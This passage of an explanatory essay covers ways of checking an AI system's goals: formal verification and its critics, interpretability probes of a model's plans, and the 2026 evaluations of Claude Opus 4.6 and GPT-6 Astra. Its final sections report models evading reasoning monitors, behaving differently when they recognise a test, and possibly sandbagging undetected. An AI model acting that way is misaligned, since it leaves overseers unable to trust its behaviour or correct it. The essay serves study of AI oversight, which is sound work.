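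Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a model, and the available models of people and societies are far too rough. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting its effects on whole human bodies over years. Dickson also thought supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the approach, because a specification can instead limit the probability of harm.

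The reply makes the aim more realistic. Engineers already work with estimated failure rates, and a proven limit of one in a million would be valuable. But the limit is only as accurate as the model that supplies the probabilities, so Dickson's objection about models still applies. Some defenders answer that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, rather than verifying arbitrary ones. That could make the proofs much easier, and AI is already good at producing proofs, but engineers would still need a specification.

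A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a specification that an AI will not exploit human psychology. Such exploitation is close to what people fear from a system with hidden aims, and it is much harder to define than two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other. Formal verification therefore looks most promising where a disaster has a physical definition and the system can cause it in only a few ways. There, it may also be easier to put a small, verifiable program between the AI and the equipment that blocks dangerous commands whatever the AI intends.

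### Proofs about what happens inside

If goals are internal representations, a verifier might prove something about them directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a first step. An automated method analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and produced a Python program that did the same. The researchers then translated the program into Dafny, a language designed for verification, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

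The proof covers every input, so it avoids the main weakness of local robustness. But Tegmark calls it a toy example, and it depends on addition having an exact definition. The proof also applies only to the extracted program, so users would have to run that program or prove that the network always gives the same output. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues show how difficult the second can be, even for a tiny transformer that finds the largest of four numbers.

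Researchers can look for traces of a goal in larger models but can't yet prove much about them. Arghal and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to walk to a goal square. They then trained probes, small classifiers used to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves mostly agreed with what the probes found.

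When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. It might have had a weak second goal of collecting keys, or it might have been treating keys as a clue to the right path. The researchers could not use the probes to tell which explanation was right, because the probes had been trained to find positions and plans.

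To prove something about a network's goals, researchers would need to identify the internal state that constitutes the goal and define what it refers to in the world. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this is possible in general, because researchers using a probe would have the same trouble as outside observers in distinguishing one goal from a slightly more specific one. With the CoinRun system, a researcher who inferred its aim from the critic would have concluded that it was trying to reach the wall, and would have been wrong about where it went. Even so, only this reply, of the three, addresses a system's aims directly, and progress in interpretability could make it much stronger.

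### The evidence developers used in 2026

Developers and outside evaluators judge a model's goals mostly from tests and monitoring. In early 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) lists its public evidence: the report itself, the system card (the developer's published account of a model's testing), outside research, METR's own measurements of the length of tasks the model can complete, and early results from unreleased tests. Anthropic also shared some evidence privately.

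OpenAI relied on similar evidence for GPT-6 Astra in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI built some of its alignment tests only after training, to check whether good behaviour carried over to new situations. OpenAI also used a "honeypot" test, which tempts the model to misbehave. It warns in the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A test can distinguish between two goals only if they lead to different behaviour in that test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere.

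Developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra models could evade these monitors, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It also found that they broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than an earlier model. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as calling the model's underlying alignment the main protection against harm and monitoring an additional layer. OpenAI also wrote that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".
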